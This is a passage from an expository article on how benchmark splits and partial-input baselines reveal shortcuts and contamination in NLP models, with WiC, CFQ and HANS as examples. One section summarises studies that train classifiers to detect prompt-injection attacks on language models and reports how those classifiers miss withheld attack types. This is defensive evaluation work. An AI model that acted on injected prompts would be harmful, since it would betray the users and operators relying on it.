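Csordás and colleagues favour using both ordinary and changed development and test sets, with a harder change in the test set. If the training sentences have up to 20 words, for example, the changed development set could have sentences of 21 to 30 words and the changed test set longer ones. For changes that can't be graded this way, they suggest developing on some datasets and testing on others, which works only if the datasets pose similar problems. *Improving Meta-Learning Generalization with Activation-Based Early-Stopping* (2022) considers deciding when to stop training from results on a third dataset, unlike both the training data and the target data, and notes that different datasets lead to different stopping times. *Towards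 a Comparative Framework for Compositional AI Models* (2025) includes an option that takes less work, which is to make a development set from the harder items in the ordinary one.

A developer with two development sets can use each for a different purpose. *WOODS* (2022), a collection of benchmarks on data recorded over time, uses the ordinary set to stop each training run early, then a separate set of unfamiliar data to choose among the resulting models. Tuning therefore uses the unfamiliar data only once per run. On a task like COGS, however, early stopping based on the ordinary set could end every run too soon, so training for a fixed number of steps would be safer.

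The developer could also combine the two scores. Of the two WiC models above, A gets 90% and 60% while B gets 75% on both, so an equal average gives a tie and choosing by the lower score favours B. *Rethinking the Evaluation Protocol of Domain Generalization* (2023) cites evidence from Idrissi and colleagues that choosing by the worst-scoring group can work much better than choosing by the average. The paper's objection is that this requires knowing the groups, which some methods claim not to need. For shared words, a program can easily find the groups by checking whether each target word occurs in training.

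WiC's development set could serve as both sets. If its overlap with the training set is close to the test set's 36%, about 230 of its 638 items have a target word seen in training and about 410 have a new one. At 75% accuracy, the 95% margin of error would be about 5.6 points for the seen words and 4.2 for the new ones, compared with 3.4 for the whole set.

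## Holding out combinations, clusters or sources instead of words

A lexical split tests a model on new words. Designers can also leave the words alone and make something else new.

| What the designer holds out | What stays the same | What is new in the test |
|---|---|---|
| Words | The task and the kind of text | The words in the positions that matter |
| Combinations | The words and how common they are | How the words go together |
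| Clusters | The dataset | A whole group of similar items |
| Sources or templates | The task | The collection, template or type that the items come from |

### Familiar parts in new combinations

*Measuring Compositional Generalization* (Keysers, Schärli and colleagues, 2019) calls the basic parts of an item its atoms and the ways they are combined its compounds. In its ideal split, training and test have the same atoms in the same proportions, but their compounds differ as much as possible.

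Suppose a dataset has four instructions: "wash the cup", "wash the pan", "dry the cup" and "dry the pan". The verbs and nouns are the atoms, and each verb-noun pair is a compound.

| Split | Training | Test | Discarded | Atom divergence | Compound divergence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| By combination | wash cup, dry pan | wash pan, dry cup | none | 0 | 1 |
| Lexical | wash cup | dry pan | wash pan, dry cup | 1 | 1 |

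A model that fails on "dry the pan" after the lexical split may not have learned the words. In the split by combination, all four words occur in training, so unknown words can't explain the failure. For this reason, Keysers and colleagues keep the atom divergence low, at no more than .02, while raising the compound divergence.

Both divergences are 1 minus a Chernoff coefficient, which measures how far two distributions overlap:

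*C* = Σₖ *p*ₖ^α *q*ₖ^(1 − α)

Here *p*ₖ is the share of atom or compound *k* in the training set and *q*ₖ is its share in the test set. *C* is 1 if the shares are identical and 0 if the sets have nothing in common. For atoms, Keysers and colleagues set α to .5, which treats the two sets alike. For compounds they set it to .1, because it matters more whether a compound occurs in training than how often it does.

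The choice of α matters when a few examples of the test combinations appear in training. Suppose "wash the pan" and "dry the cup" each make up 1% of the training instructions and half of the test instructions, while the other two instructions each make up 49% of training. The atoms still match perfectly. With α at .1, the compound divergence falls from 1 to .32, because both test combinations now appear in training. With α at .5, it would fall only to .86.

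Keysers and colleagues applied this to CFQ, a dataset of 239,357 computer-generated questions, mostly about films, that a model must translate into database queries. The atoms are the 443 rules that generate the questions, and the compounds are groups of rules that occur together. A program starts with two empty sets and adds one question at a time, choosing whichever keeps the divergences closest to their targets. The splits have a compound divergence of about .7 and use only half of the questions, a loss of data similar to that in Levy and colleagues' lexical split.

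Simpler splitting rules change the combinations much less between training and test. When Keysers and colleagues kept each query pattern on only one side of the split, the compound divergence was only .008, because the new patterns in the test set were made of smaller combinations that also appeared in training.

Three neural networks got 97% to 99% of the queries right on a random split and 15% to 19% on the splits with maximum compound divergence. Over many splits, compound divergence predicted accuracy much better (*R*² of .81 to .88) than the difference in length between training and test items did (.11 to .22). Keysers and colleagues tuned the networks on a random split to avoid fitting them to one kind of change.

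*Compositional Semantic Parsing with Large Language Models* (2022) reports a much higher score of 95.0% on the same splits, from a prompted language model that used about 1% of the training data. The pretraining data of such a model may have included many of the test combinations, so the compound divergence between the benchmark's training and test sets no longer measures how new the test is to the model.

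The method needs a list of atoms for each item. This list is easy to get when a program generates the data, but it can also come from human labels. *Sequential Compositional Generalization in Multimodal Models* (2024) describes a split of kitchen videos whose atoms are 97 verb classes and 300 noun classes. The split had a compound divergence above 0.6 and an atom divergence below 0.02.

It would work badly on WiC. If the atoms are the senses of "bed", the possible compounds are river with river, furniture with furniture, and river with furniture. The compound determines the label, so holding out river with furniture would put only "different meaning" items about "bed" in the test set.

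### When a new combination is not new

Compound divergence depends on how often combinations occur and doesn't account for what they do. Pruthi, D'Amour and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Compositional Generalization in Transformers*, trained small networks to apply a sequence of simple operations to a string of letters, such as sorting it, keeping only its vowels or returning its most frequent letter. Different sequences can give the same result. For example, if the most frequent letter is a vowel, a network can keep only the vowels either before or after finding that letter. A network can therefore have already learned a way to get the right answer for a test sequence that wasn't in its training data.

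Pruthi and colleagues ran every sequence on 1,000 random strings, linked two sequences if their outputs agreed at least 1% of the time, and kept all linked sequences on the same side of the split. The accuracy of networks that had learned only from final answers dropped to nearly zero. This makes sense because, under that rule, a network that reuses any function from training is right less than 1% of the time. Pruthi and colleagues conclude that designers should judge whether a combination is new by what it does. That is practical for programs, which anyone can run on random inputs, but much harder for sentences.

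Moisio, Creutz and Kurimo (2026), in *Type Diversity Enables Transformers to Generalise Compositionally*, question the link between compound divergence and difficulty. They varied the number of different constructions in the training data, for example by adding new ways to build a noun phrase, and found that more variety helped networks with new structures. They see this as contradicting the finding that accuracy falls as compound divergence rises. A likely explanation is that a richer grammar allows more combinations, so the training and test sets share fewer of them, but it also teaches the network more about how parts combine. If so, compound divergence is useful for comparing splits of one dataset but is a poor guide to how datasets differ in difficulty.

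### Holding out a region of similar items

A cluster split doesn't require a list of atoms. The designer turns each item into a vector, groups items with similar vectors and puts each group entirely in training or test. This could help with a weakness of the lexical split, where a classifier that had learned to accept "device" also accepted "appliance". The vectors of those two words are close, so a cluster split would probably put them in the same set.

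Larson and Shah (2026), in *Splytters*, collected 31 ways of splitting data in one software library. Some aim for a hard test, some for an easy one as a check, and some for sets that match. The hard ones include these:

- A cluster split sends whole clusters to the test.
- A graph-cut split treats items as nodes and the similarity between two items as the strength of the edge joining them. It divides the items where the edges it has to cut are weakest in total.
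- A minority-label split looks for items whose label is unusual in their cluster. If most reviews of horror films in a dataset are negative, the positive ones go to the test, and a model that has learned to treat horror as a bad sign gets them wrong. These items are often few, so the version in the table adds their nearest neighbours until the test set is big enough.
- A distance split sends the items farthest from the average to the test.

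Larson and Shah tested the splits on five text-classification datasets. They trained a simple linear classifier on sentence vectors from a fixed language model, using 70% of the items for training, and averaged the results over ten runs. The scores are balanced accuracies, which give each label equal weight. The first row shows accuracy on a random split, and the other rows show how many points lower it was on each of the other splits.

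| Split | TREC (questions) | SST-2 (film reviews) | AG News | CLINC-150 (user requests) | DBpedia (encyclopedia) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random: accuracy | 87.2% | 89.3% | 89.5% | 97.7% | 97.8% |
| Cluster: drop | 13.4 | 6.8 | 13.4 | 6.2 | 4.5 |
| Graph cut: drop | 36.1 | 0.0 | 32.7 | 12.9 | 12.1 |
| Minority label: drop | 34.1 | 10.5 | 33.2 | 18.8 | 15.9 |
| Distance: drop | 35.5 | 29.1 | 25.8 | 8.4 | 8.5 |

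The graph cut produced the largest drop in the table, but it produced no drop on SST-2, even though the training and test sets it made there were very different. A classifier trained to tell the two sets apart did so almost perfectly, with an AUROC of .995. The sets differed mainly in sentence length, which averaged 7.2 words in training and 15.3 in the test, and the sentiment model was about as accurate on long sentences as on short ones. A dissimilar test set is harder only if it differs in a way that affects the model's performance, so Larson and Shah recommend reporting dissimilarity together with accuracy.

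Here the classifier used the same vectors that the splitting program used to measure similarity, which might have exaggerated the drops. However, Larson and Shah also split the scanned pages of RVL-CDIP using one model's vectors and trained two quite different models on those pages, and accuracy still fell by 12 to 24 points.

The performance drops are harder to interpret because a distance split fills the test set with unusual items, some of which would be difficult whatever the training set contained, and also removes unusual items from training. As with a lexical split, a designer could separate these effects by keeping the test set fixed and training two models, one with other unusual items and one without.

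The size of the drop also depends on the settings. When Larson and Shah varied the number of clusters in the minority-label split from 5 to 200, the drop on a typical dataset changed by about 16 points. With 31 methods and adjustable settings, anyone who wants a model to look bad can probably find a split that makes it look bad. Larson and Shah advise always reporting results on the random split as well, along with the exact method and settings. Choosing the method before seeing any scores would be safer still.

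### Holding out a source or a template

A random split can put items from the same source in both the training and test sets. In *Prompt Injection Detection using DeBERTa-v3*, Akhi (2026) built 5,441 prompts from templates and trained a small language model to sort them into harmless prompts and malicious ones, meaning inputs meant to make a language model misbehave. On a random split, the model classified 100% of the test prompts correctly in every run, but about 70% of those prompts had the same first 50 characters as a training prompt.

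Akhi then made a split that kept three types of attack out of training and separated the documents and individual instructions used to build the prompts. Accuracy fell to 75.5%, only 9.5 percentage points above the 66.0% that calling every prompt malicious would have scored.

Nearly all the errors were missed attacks, and in a repeat of the experiment every missed attack belonged to a withheld type. The model caught 18.2% of the 300 test prompts in the largest withheld type and 88.1% of the 180 in the next largest. If the sizes of those two types had been swapped, overall accuracy would have been about 7 points higher. A score on held-out types therefore needs to be broken down by type, since the average depends on how many items of each type the designer happened to write.

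Adding 24 prompts from the two large types to the training set raised accuracy on the remaining prompts of those types and the harmless prompts from 66.7% to 96.5%. But on harmless prompts that Akhi wrote in the same form as the largest type, accuracy fell from 92.0% to 9.3%. The model had learned to treat the form itself as malicious. The main test set could not reveal this because all its prompts in that form were attacks. Designers who hold out a type should include both harmless and malicious examples of it.

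Fomin (2026), in *When Benchmarks Lie*, held out whole datasets. Fomin, who works for the security company Zenity, combined 18 public collections with about 105,000 prompts and trained probes on the internal vectors of four language models. Ordinary cross-validation mixes the collections, so every test prompt has relatives from its own collection in training. The alternative is to train on all collections but one, test on the one left out, and repeat this for each. (Fomin merged two very similar collections, which left 17.)

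A probe on Llama 3.1 8B had an AUROC of .996 with cross-validation and .912 with whole collections left out. Across the four models, the gap ranged from 8.0 to 16.5 points. Part of the gap may come from pooling, since a different probe scores each left-out collection and those scores may not be on the same scale.

Six of the collections contain only malicious prompts and five only harmless ones, so a classifier can often use the collection as a shortcut to the label. A classifier could identify a prompt's collection 86% to 97% of the time, depending on the vectors it used. This shortcut can't fully explain the gap, because the gap was also large for most collections that contain both labels. When Fomin removed 14 features that seemed to depend on particular collections, the AUROC hardly changed, and Fomin does not claim that those features cause the gap.

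Leaving out one collection may still leave a similar one in training. Two of the collections consist of direct requests for harmful content. The probe classified 71.1% of their prompts correctly when one collection was left out at a time, but only 44.6% when both were left out. As Fomin acknowledges, the result of a source split depends on which sources are available and how similar they are.

WiC could also be split by source, with training items from WordNet and test items from Wiktionary. But the two dictionaries may divide a word into senses differently, so a lower score could come from a change in what the labels mean.

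### The argument over random splits

Researchers disagree about which split should be the default. Much of the disagreement arises because they use splits both to decide which of two systems is better and to predict how well a system will do on new data.

Gorman and Bedrick (2019), in *We need to talk about standard splits*, studied how to compare programs that label each word in a sentence with its part of speech. Researchers had compared such programs for years on one fixed split of *Wall Street Journal* articles. Gorman and Bedrick ran six of them and confirmed the published ranking on that split, where each newer program was significantly better than the one before.

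Gorman and Bedrick then repeated the comparison on twenty random splits. Four of the five steps in the ranking held up in at least nineteen of them. The exception was the step from LAPOS to the Stanford tagger, where the Stanford tagger was significantly better in only one split. On a version of the data with newly checked labels, it was worse than LAPOS in fourteen of the twenty. Its lead on the fixed split seems to have been accidental, and Gorman and Bedrick recommend testing claims of progress on several random splits.

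They did not show that random splits predict scores on other text. Accuracy was slightly higher on their random splits than on the fixed one, probably because sentences from the same article were in both the training and test data. Szymański and Gorman (2020), in *Is the Best Better?*, later estimated a probability of over 80% that LAPOS and the Stanford tagger are equally accurate for practical purposes. They state that such estimates require the datasets to be a representative sample of the data that matters.

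Søgaard, Ebert and colleagues (2020) challenge that condition in *We Need to Talk About Random Splits*. For seven tasks, they compared scores on several kinds of split with scores on new samples from similar sources, such as another news agency or the following day's tweets. In their adversarial split, a program makes the test set as distant from the training set as it can. The table covers six of the tasks and shows the share of a simple baseline's error that each model removed, so higher is better.

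| Task | Random split | Long sentences held out | Adversarial split | New sample |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Labelling parts of speech | .962 | .960 | .944 | .927 |
| Identifying a word from a sentence's vector | .527 | .232 | .250 | .279 |
| Detecting swapped words | .808 | .695 | .706 | .450 |
| Writing headlines | .095 | .062 | .040 | .069 |
| Predicting emojis | .125 | .196 | −.040 | .091 |
| Classifying news | .681 | .720 | .634 | .618 |

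The random split overestimated performance on all of these and on the seventh task, judging translation quality. The adversarial split came closer to the new sample on five of the seven, but its average advantage comes mostly from the two tasks about words in a sentence's vector, which share a model and a source of text. On the other five, the two methods have similar average squared errors (about .005 and .004).

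In one example from Søgaard and colleagues, two versions of a part-of-speech program ranked differently on random splits and on the new sample. Removing a component lowered the program's score on random splits from .962 to .952 but raised it on the new sample from .927 to .930. Repeating the random split more often would not have corrected the ranking, because every repetition draws on the same articles.

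Liu and Dorr (2024), in *The Effect of Data Partitioning Strategy on Model Generalizability*, tested both claims on cutting words into meaningful parts in 19 languages. They set aside new data either at random or adversarially, then split the rest both ways. The table shows the average F1 of their best model.

| How they chose the new data | How they split the rest | F1 on the evaluation set | F1 on the new data |
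|---|---|---|---|
| At random | At random | .80 | .80 |
| At random | Adversarially | .76 | .79 |
| Adversarially | At random | .80 | .65 |
| Adversarially | Adversarially | .67 | .59 |

Random splits perfectly predicted performance on random new data because the evaluation set and the new data were random samples of the same words. When the new data were unusual, the random split overestimated performance by 15 points and the adversarial split by 8. Each method predicted performance best on new data chosen the same way, so the experiment doesn't show which kind of new data people will meet in practice.

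Random splits were slightly better for ranking the four models. The order on the evaluation set matched the order on the new data in 91.5% of cases with random splits and 90.3% with adversarial ones. With unusual new data, the figures were 78.7% and 75.8%. This supports Gorman and Bedrick on the question they asked, at least for this task. The models trained on random splits also scored higher on the new data.

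Adversarial splits, which test a model on the texts farthest from its training data, don't represent any particular use, so their scores don't predict how well the model will do in practice. On SST-2, the methods in *Splytters* lowered accuracy by 0 to 29 points, and the data don't show which drop a user should expect. An adversarial score isn't a safe lower limit either, since in four of the seven tasks that Søgaard and colleagues tested, the model did even worse on the new sample than on the adversarial split.

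The objection matters less if the aim is to find weaknesses. A large drop in performance on a minority-label split suggests that a model relies on the usual label for a topic, which is worth knowing even if no user's data look like that test set. To predict performance in use, a designer does better to copy a change that users will face, as Gupta did with later purchases and new suppliers. *On Challenges in Evaluation Methodology* (2026), a review, also concludes that the right choice depends on the purpose.

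Søgaard and colleagues would prefer several independently collected test sets to any split of one dataset. The items that Zhou and colleagues wrote in the WiC format are a step in that direction, but they cover only 20 target words, too few to replace WiC's own test set.

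## Shortcuts that no split rule removes

A split can only separate items from one another. It cannot remove a cue within the items themselves or change the data a model was pretrained on.

In WiC, two sentences that use a word in the same sense often have similar topics. A model could ignore the target word and answer "same meaning" whenever the topics match. Suppose this rule works for 65% of the items the dictionaries can supply. It will then work for about 65% of the test items, even if the sets share no words, sentences or sources, because a model can still compare the topics of the two sentences in each item. A designer could put the exceptions in the test set, as the minority-label split does. That would expose a model that relies on topics, but the cue would remain in the data, and developers could build models that reverse it, as happened with VQA-CP.

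### Hiding part of each item

A partial-input baseline measures how much a model can achieve with such cues. The designer hides the same part of every item, then retrains and tests the model on what remains. Without retraining, the model might do badly only because it had never been trained on incomplete items.

Liu, McCarthy and Korhonen trained BERT in four ways for several tasks about word meaning. One model received complete items, one received the contexts with a blank in place of the target word, and one received only the target word. The last received no input at all, so it could learn only how common each label was. They compared the scores with this formula:

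bias = (partial − label-only) / (full − label-only)

The bias is the proportion of a model's gain over the label-only score that it keeps when it sees only one part of the item. Suppose a model scores 50% with the labels alone, 65% with the contexts alone and 67% with the complete item. The bias is then (65 − 50)/(67 − 50), or .88. The plain ratio of 65 to 67 is .97, which is misleading because guessing would already give .75.

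The next table gives context-only scores that Liu, Ponti and colleagues measured with multilingual BERT. The bias column takes the label-only score as 50%.

| Dataset | Contexts only | Complete item | Context bias | People, complete item |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WiC | 65.1% | 67.1% | .88 | 80.0% |
| XL-WiC, German | 75.0% | 81.0% | .81 | 74.0% |
| MCL-WiC, English | 82.6% | 83.3% | .98 | 96.8% |
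| AM2iCo, English and Chinese, before the added items | 78.2% | 79.8% | .95 | 86.0% |

On WiC, BERT lost only two points when it could not see the word that the question was about. On the development set, however, Liu, McCarthy and Korhonen found an average context bias of 1.055 for an English version of BERT, meaning it did slightly better without that word. BERT beat guessing by so little on WiC that a one-point error in the context-only score shifts the bias by about .06, so the exact value matters less than its being close to 1.

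The original WiC experiments already contained a hint of this. Pilehvar and Camacho-Collados tested a system that averages the vectors of all the words in each context and compares the two averages. It does not represent how the target word is used, yet it scored 58.7%. The best system, a large version of BERT, scored 65.5%, so comparing whole contexts achieved more than half of the best system's gain over guessing.

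### People with the same blanks

Liu, McCarthy and Korhonen also had two annotators each judge 100 WiC items without the target word, 50 of which they had in common. The annotators got 61% right, compared with about 65% for BERT. The sample is too small to show that BERT is better at this, since the margin of error for 150 items is about 8 points. It is much clearer that the target word helps people more than it helps BERT. Other annotators had reached about 80% on complete WiC items, so the word seems to add nearly 20 points to people's accuracy and about two to BERT's.

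One item shows why people need to see the word. Its contexts are "Google represents a new breed of entrepreneurs" and "The breed of tulip", and its label is "different meaning". An annotator who saw blanks guessed that the word was "type", which means the same thing in both contexts, and answered "same meaning". After seeing "breed", the same annotator gave the correct label. BERT answered "different meaning" whether it saw a blank, "breed" or "type".

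Liu, McCarthy and Korhonen looked at 20 items that BERT had labelled correctly without seeing the target word and people had not. For 11 of them, people had thought of another word that fitted both contexts and changed the answer. When those words were put in, BERT kept its old answer for 7 of the 11. These items can't show how often BERT ignores the target word, because they were selected from items on which BERT and people disagreed.

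Liu, McCarthy and Korhonen acknowledge that BERT may be better than people at recovering the hidden word, because it learned language largely by filling in missing words. If a model works out that the word is "breed" and then compares its two uses, it is doing what WiC's designers intended. The 7 unchanged answers suggest that recovering the word is only part of the explanation. But nobody has identified the cues that BERT uses on WiC, and similarity of topic is only the most obvious candidate.

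The low overlap between WiC's sets supports Pilehvar and Camacho-Collados's claim about pattern matching only for patterns tied to particular words or sentences. A model can also match patterns by comparing contexts, which works on words and sentences it has never seen. BERT stayed far below human accuracy on WiC, but the points it did gain may have depended little on the target word.

### Items that punish a shortcut

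AM2iCo deals with the problem by adding the items that have two different target words. Each one keeps both passages of a "same meaning" pair but changes the target word in one of them. In the paper's example, an English passage about the Apollo Moon landings is paired with a Chinese passage that describes a launch site and mentions both the Apollo spacecraft and NASA. The answer is "same meaning" if the Chinese target is the word for Apollo and "different meaning" if it is "NASA", although the passages are the same. Liu, Ponti and colleagues, who call these items adversarial, required the new target to share a Wikipedia category with the old one so that it would fit the topic equally well.

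Roughly half of AM2iCo's items are "same meaning" pairs, a quarter are ordinary "different meaning" pairs, and a quarter are adversarial pairs. A model that compared topics perfectly but ignored the target words would get all the adversarial items wrong and score about 75%. It would score 100% if those items were removed.

A model that recognised every adversarial pair from its two words and answered "same meaning" to everything else would also score 75%. BERT's scores moved in the directions these calculations imply. On the Chinese data, its context-only score fell from 78.2% to 66.0%, while its word-only score rose, as described in the section on caps.

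Liu, McCarthy and Korhonen tested BERT and people on the version with adversarial items. The biases below are again calculated with the label-only score taken as 50%.

| | Contexts only | Target words only | Complete item | Context bias | Word bias |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 66% | 61% | 71% | 16/21 = .76 | 11/21 = .52 |
| People | 69% | 68.5% | 87.9% | 19/37.9 = .50 | 18.5/37.9 = .49 |

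BERT's two biases add up to more than 1, so they are not separate portions of its gain. BERT can learn some of the same things from the contexts as from the words. It was 3 to 7.5 points behind people when given only part of an item, but 17 points behind when given the complete item. Having both parts raised people's scores by about 19 points and BERT's by 5. BERT's main weakness on this task therefore seems to be combining the word with its context.

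Even when biases are low, a model may score high without understanding word senses. It could answer "different meaning" if the topics differ or if the two target words do not translate each other, and "same meaning" otherwise. In the ideal case above, these two simple checks would get every item right. In practice, BERT's accuracy in five languages was 9 to 16 points lower on the adversarial items than on the other items.

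### When a partial score is misleading

A high partial score can come from the task itself. Liu, McCarthy and Korhonen also tested models that match a medical term in a sentence to the right entry in an encyclopedia or database. The models did slightly better with the term alone than with the whole sentence. Most medical terms have only one meaning, so the sentence added little, and it sometimes misled the models. In a sentence that mentioned two kinds of orchid, *Miltonia* and *Miltoniopsis*, the model chose the entry for *Miltonia* when the correct answer was *Miltoniopsis*. A designer who wants to test the use of context needs more ambiguous terms, which no change to the split would supply.

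A similar difficulty arises when current language models take multiple-choice tests, where the usual partial-input baseline shows the model only the answer options. *Test-Time Reasoners Are Strategic Multiple-Choice Test-Takers* (2025) describes models that infer the missing question from the options and then solve it. Because this takes skill, the paper concludes that a high score without the question does not by itself show that a benchmark is flawed. It recommends reading the models' reasoning to see how they reached the answer.

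When deciding which items to remove, a designer should distinguish items with shortcuts from items that a model can answer from the options alone. *BenchMarker* (2026) presents a toolkit that has three language models answer each item without the question and identifies shortcuts by majority vote. Models were slightly less accurate on items with shortcuts than on the others. When the analysis instead picked out every item that a model could answer from the options alone, models were much more accurate on those items than on the rest. Deleting every item that can be answered this way would probably remove many sound items along with the flawed ones.

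A low partial score can mislead too, because a different method may find cues that the first one missed. Language models shown only the answer options did worse on GoldenSwag, a version of the multiple-choice benchmark HellaSwag, than on HellaSwag itself, which suggested that GoldenSwag had weaker shortcuts. *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation* (2025) reports that models trained on the options did better on GoldenSwag, scoring 93% compared with 87% on HellaSwag. On MMMU Pro, a benchmark of questions about images with ten options each, a trained model scored 51% without seeing the question or the image, compared with 10% for guessing. A partial-input score is therefore only a minimum for how well a model can do from the visible part, and a model might score higher than BERT's 65% on WiC from the contexts.

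### Word overlap within an item

HANS, the best-known test for this kind of cue, concerns words that the two sentences of an item share. McCoy and colleagues built its 30,000 sentence pairs to find out whether models trained on MNLI judge implication by three simple rules.

| Rule: a sentence implies… | An example where the rule fails |
|---|---|
| any sentence made of its words (lexical overlap) | "The doctor was paid by the actor" does not imply "The doctor paid the actor" |
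| any unbroken sequence of its words (subsequence) | "The doctor near the actor danced" does not imply "The actor danced" |
| any complete phrase or clause within it (constituent) | "If the artist slept, the actor ran" does not imply "The artist slept" |

In the MNLI training set, McCoy and colleagues found 2,158 pairs that support the lexical-overlap rule and 261 that contradict it, so the rule is correct for 89% of the pairs it applies to. The exceptions may not keep a model from learning the rule, because in 133 of them, such as "I don't care" and "I care", only the first sentence contains a negation, and a model could handle these with a separate rule about negation.

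An ordinary test set can't reveal the problem. The 261 exceptions come from 392,702 training pairs. At that rate, a random test set of 10,000 pairs would contain about seven, and a model that got them all wrong would lose less than a tenth of a percentage point of accuracy. HANS therefore uses templates to generate as many pairs that break each rule as pairs that follow it. McCoy and colleagues also chose verbs that occur at least 50 times in MNLI in the relevant constructions, so that unfamiliar words could not explain a failure. A lexical split does the opposite, testing models on words kept out of the training set.

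BERT got 84% of MNLI right. On HANS, BERT and three older models were nearly always right when the rules gave the correct answer. When the rules gave the wrong answer, the models mostly scored below 10%, although guessing would give 50%. BERT was never right on pairs that swapped subject and object, such as "The doctor saw the lawyer" and "The lawyer saw the doctor". Three linguists averaged 97% on a sample of HANS. Crowd workers averaged only 76%, but their errors were spread evenly over the two answers, so they were probably not using the rules.

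McCoy and colleagues then added 30,000 new pairs of the same types to the training data. Most of the models did very well on HANS after this, and BERT's score on MNLI hardly changed. But in another run, the examples meant to break one shortcut created another, as in AM2iCo. This run left out passive sentences that imply the second sentence but kept those that do not. BERT then got every example of the missing type wrong, perhaps because it had learned that a passive sentence never implies the second sentence.

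Ravuru and Srivastava found that a base-size BERT trained on MNLI in the ordinary way still had this weakness. It correctly classified 9.5% of the pairs that break the lexical-overlap rule. A version trained to rely less on the shortcuts their method had found reached 54.3%, but scored about one point lower on MNLI. The results varied greatly between training runs, with a standard deviation of 19 points for the improved version.

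Results for larger language models depend on the model and the prompt. Yuan, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *Do LLMs Overcome Shortcut Learning?*, tested several such models on 3,000 HANS pairs for each rule. The table shows accuracy on the lexical-overlap pairs.

| Model and prompt | Rule works | Rule fails |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, no examples | 96.7% | 100.0% |
| Mistral 7B, no examples | 53.9% | 96.2% |
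| Llama 2 70B, no examples | 66.9% | 40.7% |
| Llama 2 70B, three examples | 100.0% | 3.6% |

Both columns are needed to judge whether a model avoided the shortcut. Mistral rejected nearly half of the true implications, so the last column alone doesn't show that it did. GPT-4 had no trouble with lexical overlap, but it correctly classified only 73.5% of the pairs that break the subsequence rule and 80.0% of those that break the constituent rule.

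Three examples in the prompt made Llama 2 follow the rule almost without exception. Madaan, Esiobu and colleagues (2024), in *Lost in Inference*, found the opposite with Llama 3.1 and Mistral models, which did poorly on HANS without examples and much better with even one. The results may differ because Yuan and colleagues took their examples from MNLI, where word overlap usually signals implication, while Madaan and colleagues took theirs from the benchmark they were testing. Madaan and colleagues also used models that had not been trained as chat assistants. All of these models are now several generations old, so the results are mainly useful as history.

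### Exposure before the benchmark's own training

BERT learned the task from the benchmark's training set, but a language model that answers from a prompt doesn't use that set. The overlap between the training and test sets therefore no longer limits what the model may have seen. A model that only memorizes WiC's training labels can score at most about 68%, but this limit rises to 100% if the model was trained on the test items elsewhere.

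A model's training data may contain the test items with their labels, the texts that the designer took them from, or other versions of the same content. How much a source text reveals about the labels depends on the benchmark. Madaan and colleagues trained two language models themselves so that they could search the training text for sequences of eight tokens (words or pieces of words) that also occur in test items. They found almost none from HANS and a great many from MNLI, but the models scored no higher on the full MNLI test set than on the part without matches. They suspect that the matches are mostly from the first sentence of each pair, which the builders of MNLI took from public texts. Such a text doesn't reveal whether it implies the second sentence, which somebody wrote later.

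A WiC item is much more vulnerable, because its label comes from how the dictionary groups example sentences. A model that had memorized the WordNet entry for "bed" could label every WordNet-based item for that word without having seen WiC.

### New WiC items from an old dictionary

Zhou and colleagues (September 2026) built a new dataset from the nouns and verbs in WordNet 3.1 to avoid items that models might have memorised from the original WiC. It has 1,185 items about 924 target words, with 594 labelled "same meaning" and 591 "different meaning". They gave the models no training items, only instructions and the two contexts. One version of the prompt also listed the target word's possible senses. The table shows accuracy when the models answered without an explanation.

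| Model | No senses listed | Senses listed |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3, 70B | 75.1% | 80.4% |
| DeepSeek-R1 distilled, 70B | 73.5% | 77.6% |
| DeepSeek-R1 distilled, 8B | 69.9% | 76.4% |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 68.6% | 69.5% |
| Mistral 7B | 59.7% | 63.5% |
| Llama 3, 8B | 59.1% | 64.1% |
| Mean | 67.7% | 71.9% |

These are open models from 2023 to early 2025, so the scores don't show what the strongest models can do in late 2026. Asking for an explanation first made little difference, with means of 66.8% and 71.4%.

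No model could have seen a file of the new dataset's pairs with their labels, but the sentences may still have been in its training data. One item pairs "tar the roads" with "tar the roof", which WordNet gives as examples of the same sense, "coat with tar". The low scores suggest that these models either had not memorized most of the entries or could not use what they had memorized, but a larger model might do better at both.

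Memorizing WordNet would help a model most where WordNet's distinctions are hard to guess. For example, the new dataset treats "room for improvement" and "room to pass" as different meanings. Zhou and colleagues had people review 140 of the models' errors, and in 76 cases the reviewers agreed with the model rather than the label. On such items, a model would score better by remembering WordNet than by reading carefully.

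Listing the senses raised the mean by about four points. Zhou and colleagues think this is partly because the list shows how fine a distinction to make, but they note that definitions also add information about the word. The experiment also could not rule out that the definitions led a model to recall the WordNet entry.

The cue from the contexts also remains. On Zhou and colleagues' other dataset, which has 20 target words with clearly distinct senses, the models leaned towards "different meaning". Without listed senses or explanations, they got 94.0% of the "different meaning" items right but only 55.8% of the "same meaning" ones. Zhou and colleagues attribute this to the models drawing overly fine distinctions, which their annotators found in 32 of 120 errors. A model that answered "different meaning" whenever the topics differed would show the same lean. Testing the models with the target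 word hidden would help separate the two explanations.

### Duplicates in different words

Developers usually search their training text for test items by matching sequences of words. Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026), in *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, looked instead for semantic duplicates, texts that have the same content as a test item but may share few of its words. They call exposure to these duplicates "soft contamination".

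Researchers studied Olmo 3, a language model whose developers publish its training data. They turned 1% of its pretraining data and all of its later training data into vectors, and compared these with the vectors of test items. For two programming benchmarks, another language model then judged whether the 100 closest matches to each item were duplicates. All 257 tasks in MBPP, a set of short Python exercises, had at least one duplicate, as did 77.5% of the 468 problems from CodeForces, a site for programming competitions. The CodeForces figure fell to 28.4% when they checked only the closest match, so the result depends heavily on how many matches are checked. They may have missed duplicates because they searched so little of the pretraining data, but mistakes by the judging model could also have inflated the figures.

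Spiesberger and colleagues also found exact copies of at least 49.5% of the 1,000 logic puzzles in ZebraLogic in the data for the last stage of Olmo 3's training. The model's score on ZebraLogic rose from 28.4% to 32.9% during that stage, and they think the copies are a likely reason. They found no duplicates for MuSR, a benchmark of murder mysteries that require several steps of reasoning.

To measure the effect of duplicates, researchers trained Olmo 3 further on versions of half the items in a benchmark, then tested it on both halves.

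| Extra training | MuSR, seen half | MuSR, other half | ZebraLogic, seen half | ZebraLogic, other half | MBPP, seen half | MBPP, other half |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (whole benchmark) | 66.0% | 66.0% | 36.9% | 36.9% | 46.4% | 46.4% |
| Exact copies | 87.9% | 87.3% | 48.4% | 43.4% | 63.0% | 48.8% |
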